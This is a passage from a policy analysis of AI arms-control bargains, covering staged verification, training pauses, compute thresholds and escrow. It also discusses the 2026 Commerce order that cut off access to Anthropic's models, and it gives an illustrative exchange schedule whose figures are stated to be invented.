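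| Deleting a model | Nobody can prove that no copy survives | At once from a hidden copy, or else by training it again |
| Moving researchers to other work | Interviews and whistleblowers | Within weeks, because they keep what they know |

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. That is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They estimate that a cluster of 1,000 H100s, a common AI chip, could pass the limit in under twelve days, and a cluster of 100,000 in less than three hours.

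A recipient that pauses large training runs but keeps its chips can resume almost at once, so the provider sees the pause as a small concession. But the recipient cannot recover the lost time, and its loss grows every month. If AI is advancing quickly, six months without large training runs may leave a country much further behind than six months without producing plutonium would.

Deletion has a worse fault, which is that the provider cannot tell an honest recipient from one that keeps a copy of its model on a hidden drive. If the provider demands deletion early in a deal, only the honest recipients lose their models, which may have been very expensive to train, and these are the partners it had least reason to worry about.

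Even a declaration can endanger the state that makes it. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows parties, as a last resort, to destroy AI hardware that a state is using to build superintelligence, so a declared list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about the uranium survey in the American plan of 1946.

Many countries have no frontier AI programme to pause. Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. A provider that rewards a country without a programme may get a promise that requires no change from that country. If it rewards only countries that have programmes, it gives the others a reason to start one. It could offer every country a small benefit for accepting inspection and save the larger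 ones for countries that actually stop something, but this would reduce the incentive to start a programme without removing it.

### When access stops for the provider's own reasons

A provider may cut off access for reasons unrelated to the recipient's behaviour. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models.

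The department published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls, but Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law, aimed at the mere use of a model, and reported concern among developers and their customers. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

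Commerce lifted the controls after less than three weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. Some "trusted" American organisations had regained Mythos 5 the week before, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), so foreign users came last.

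A recipient that had paused its own training in return for these models would have lost nineteen days of service, which it could probably have tolerated. But on the first day it could not have known the break would be short, so it might have restarted training, and the provider would then have accused it of a breach. North Korea's plutonium freeze ended similarly in 2002, after the fuel deliveries stopped.

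Negotiators could write a rule for such cases. For example, the provider could suspend a model for up to thirty days over a safety problem, as long as it supplied an older model or paid compensation in the meantime. The recipient would keep its pause in place until the thirty days ran out. A provider would probably insist on this power, since governments are unlikely to promise to keep a dangerous product on sale.

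Guaranteeing access would be harder than cutting it off, because the benefits belong largely to private firms, as did the banking services that Iran wanted after 2015. Washington needed only a letter to stop a company from serving foreigners, but it would probably need contracts or a new law to make a company serve them.

### An illustrative five-stage schedule

The schedule below is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. The provider is a group of governments that host leading AI companies. The recipient has several large data centres and a training programme some way behind the frontier. The provider delivers benefits at the start of each month, and each side measures its exposure in points, using its own valuation.

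| Stage | Recipient's step | Provider's step | Trigger for moving on | Detection lag | Exposure in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration (3 months) | Lists every cluster of more than 1,000 chips | Hosted computing, costing 1 point a month | The list matches sales records and a sample of visits | 3 months | Provider 3, recipient 2 |
| 2. Inspection (6 months) | Lets inspectors and monitoring equipment into the listed sites | Metered access to older models, 2 points a month | Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use | 1 month | Provider 4, recipient 3 |
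| 3. Pause (12 months) | Trains nothing above an agreed size | Metered access to the best models on sale, 4 points a month | Twelve clean monthly reports | Days at a listed site, 3 months at a hidden one | Provider 4 or 16, recipient 5 |
| 4. Relocation (12 months) | Keeps the pause and moves its largest clusters to a monitored site in a third country, using them remotely | The same access plus rent for the clusters, 5 points a month | The host has counted the last batch | A day for the moved chips, 3 months for a hidden site | Provider 5 or 20, recipient up to 13 |
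| 5. Renewal (year by year) | Keeps the pause and leaves the clusters abroad | The same, plus a share of AI revenue, 6 points a month | A yearly report renews the exchange | As in stage 4 | Provider 6 or 24, recipient 13 |

The provider goes first each month because it can absorb the loss of a few points and can stop quickly. In the first two stages, the recipient risks mainly the information it reveals. From the third stage it also risks having to restart its programme, and from the fourth it risks temporarily losing the use of its clusters if the host delays returning them.

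The provider's second figure is for cheating at a hidden site, which takes three months to find. In stage 3, the figure is 4 × (1 + 3) = 16 points. Delivering benefits weekly would reduce it only to about 13, while finding hidden sites a month sooner would reduce it to 12.

The recipient never has to delete a model or destroy a chip. The provider gives up 123 points over the first 33 months and 72 a year after that, and a critic could fairly object that this secures only temporary restraint. Still, the United States used fuel oil in the same way from 1994 to 2002 and got eight years without new plutonium. The AI bargain also has no final payment after which the recipient could take its money and leave. To keep it that way, the two sides should agree on each renewal a year ahead.

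They also need rules for leaving. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and meanwhile remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. That protects the others, but a recipient whose access had stopped would have to give up its chips too. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. In the illustrative schedule, four months would suit a recipient that leaves while the provider is still meeting its obligations, but a recipient that has lost its access should be free to restart as soon as the thirty-day suspension ends.

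### What could a third party hold?

Under this schedule, the provider could deposit a year's rent for the clusters, or 12 points, in an escrow account. The bank would release one point a month as long as the host confirmed that the chips were still there.

Reserved computing capacity could work much the same way. The provider would pay a cloud company in a neutral country for computing time, which the recipient could use once inspectors had filed their report. Time on today's chips will lose value as faster chips appear, so the contract should promise a sum of money to spend on whatever computing is available at that point.

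A third party could also hold the weights of a model and run it for the recipient if the provider cut off access. The holder would have to guard the weights against theft. The June order applied to re-exports as well as exports, so under a similar order a neutral holder might need an American licence to give the recipient access. The provider could grant that licence when it deposited the weights, but might be able to revoke the licence later.

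Nobody can deposit a lead in capability, because it is the gap between two programmes that are both still developing. A provider also cannot deposit models that its companies have not yet built, and those models may account for most of a long deal's value.

The third-country site in the schedule is closer to a hostage than to an escrow, since the recipient stands to lose its chips if it cheats. Scher and colleagues mention this option, along with kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Kill switches would make both sides hesitate to leave the deal, but they would also let each side cripple the other in a crisis unrelated to AI.

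### Can inspectors keep up?

Inspectors in Iran could rely on a bomb needing about the same amount of uranium each year. But the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year as methods improve, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, by stage 5 of the illustrative schedule, a training run at the agreed limit would produce a model that would have needed about twenty times as much computing at the start. The recipient could then obey every rule and still build the kind of system that the provider offered benefits to prevent.

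The parties could restrict research on better training methods, as Scher and colleagues propose, or lower the limit over time. But in Scher and colleagues' draft, amendments take effect once an Executive Council agrees, and its first members would be the United States and China. Other countries could only make recommendations, so a country that accepted one limit for a given benefit might soon face a stricter limit for the same benefit, much as North Korea faced earlier verification in 2008. It would be fairer to write the reductions into the schedule at the start, or to raise the benefit whenever the limit falls. A fixed schedule might not keep up with a sudden advance, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

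Shorter stages would help more. The illustrative schedule takes nine months to reach the pause, which is a long time in this field. Scher and colleagues would have countries register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 within ten days and clusters of 100 within a hundred days. Most of these deadlines fall just before a cluster of that size could break the training limit. A deal could similarly combine the first three stages for the largest sites and cover smaller ones later. The recipient would then have to open its most valuable sites before the provider had proved reliable, so it could reasonably ask for a larger advance.

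Hidden sites are a harder problem, although the largest data centres are probably easier to find than centrifuge halls. A site with more than 10,000 chips covers a lot of ground, gives off heat and needs power lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues judge that satellites are only somewhat useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips and no real help with smaller ones. They also estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

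If 1% of the lower figure ended up in one secret cluster, that cluster could complete seven runs at the limit during a three-month detection lag. The 16 points the provider lost in payments would then be a minor part of the damage. A finished run would leave no physical trace like the uranium particles that inspectors found at undeclared sites in Iran, so inspectors would have to rely more on chip sales records and on people. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other countries, whatever the size of the cluster.

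### What if the provider no longer needs the deal?

If a provider promises five years of access to a particular model, that access may be worth almost nothing after two years because better models are free. The deal can instead promise access that keeps pace with the frontier, for example to every new model within sixty days of its release. But a company could keep its best systems for internal use and release something weaker. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may meet the most resistance when AI matters most strategically. That is also when the recipient would most want the provider to keep its word.

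A share in the profits would be harder to weaken. Among other options, Dennis and colleagues describe an international fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. If the leading companies pulled further ahead, the recipient's payments would probably grow. A government could still freeze the shares, as the United States has frozen Iran's money, so a neutral custodian should hold them.

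The recipient would also lose bargaining power during the pause. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at around six months, and Finke at around seven. If China paused for a year while American companies continued at the same pace, a seven-month gap would grow to about nineteen months. China's threat to restart would worry Washington less, and Washington would have less reason to keep providing benefits. This is close to Fearon's model, in which each concession weakens a state in the next round. It differs from the nuclear cases, since no amount of American progress would have made a North Korean bomb harmless.

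Concern for its reputation might not be enough to make such a provider keep its promises. Finke assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips, so the main reason to comply is to avoid a reputation for cheating. That reputation is very damaging if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with the rest, which Finke considers uncertain.

A recipient would be safer with several independent providers. If two providers each have a 10% chance of cutting off access in a given year, and the risks are unrelated, the chance that both do is 1%. But the chance that at least one does is 19%, so each must be able to cover for the other. Otherwise one provider's default can disrupt the whole exchange, as happened when Japan withheld its share of North Korea's fuel.

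Two American companies would not be independent in this sense, because the US government could stop both with a single order. The recipient would need providers in two countries, most obviously the United States and China. But each might demand that the recipient drop the other. Dennis and colleagues note that leading states may share AI partly to limit their competitors' influence.

The most direct way to stop the gap from growing is for the provider to accept limits too. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both stop training above the threshold, so neither would be offering the other benefits to fall behind. They would still have to agree on who opens its data centres first. The leading country would also give up more, and might want something in return.
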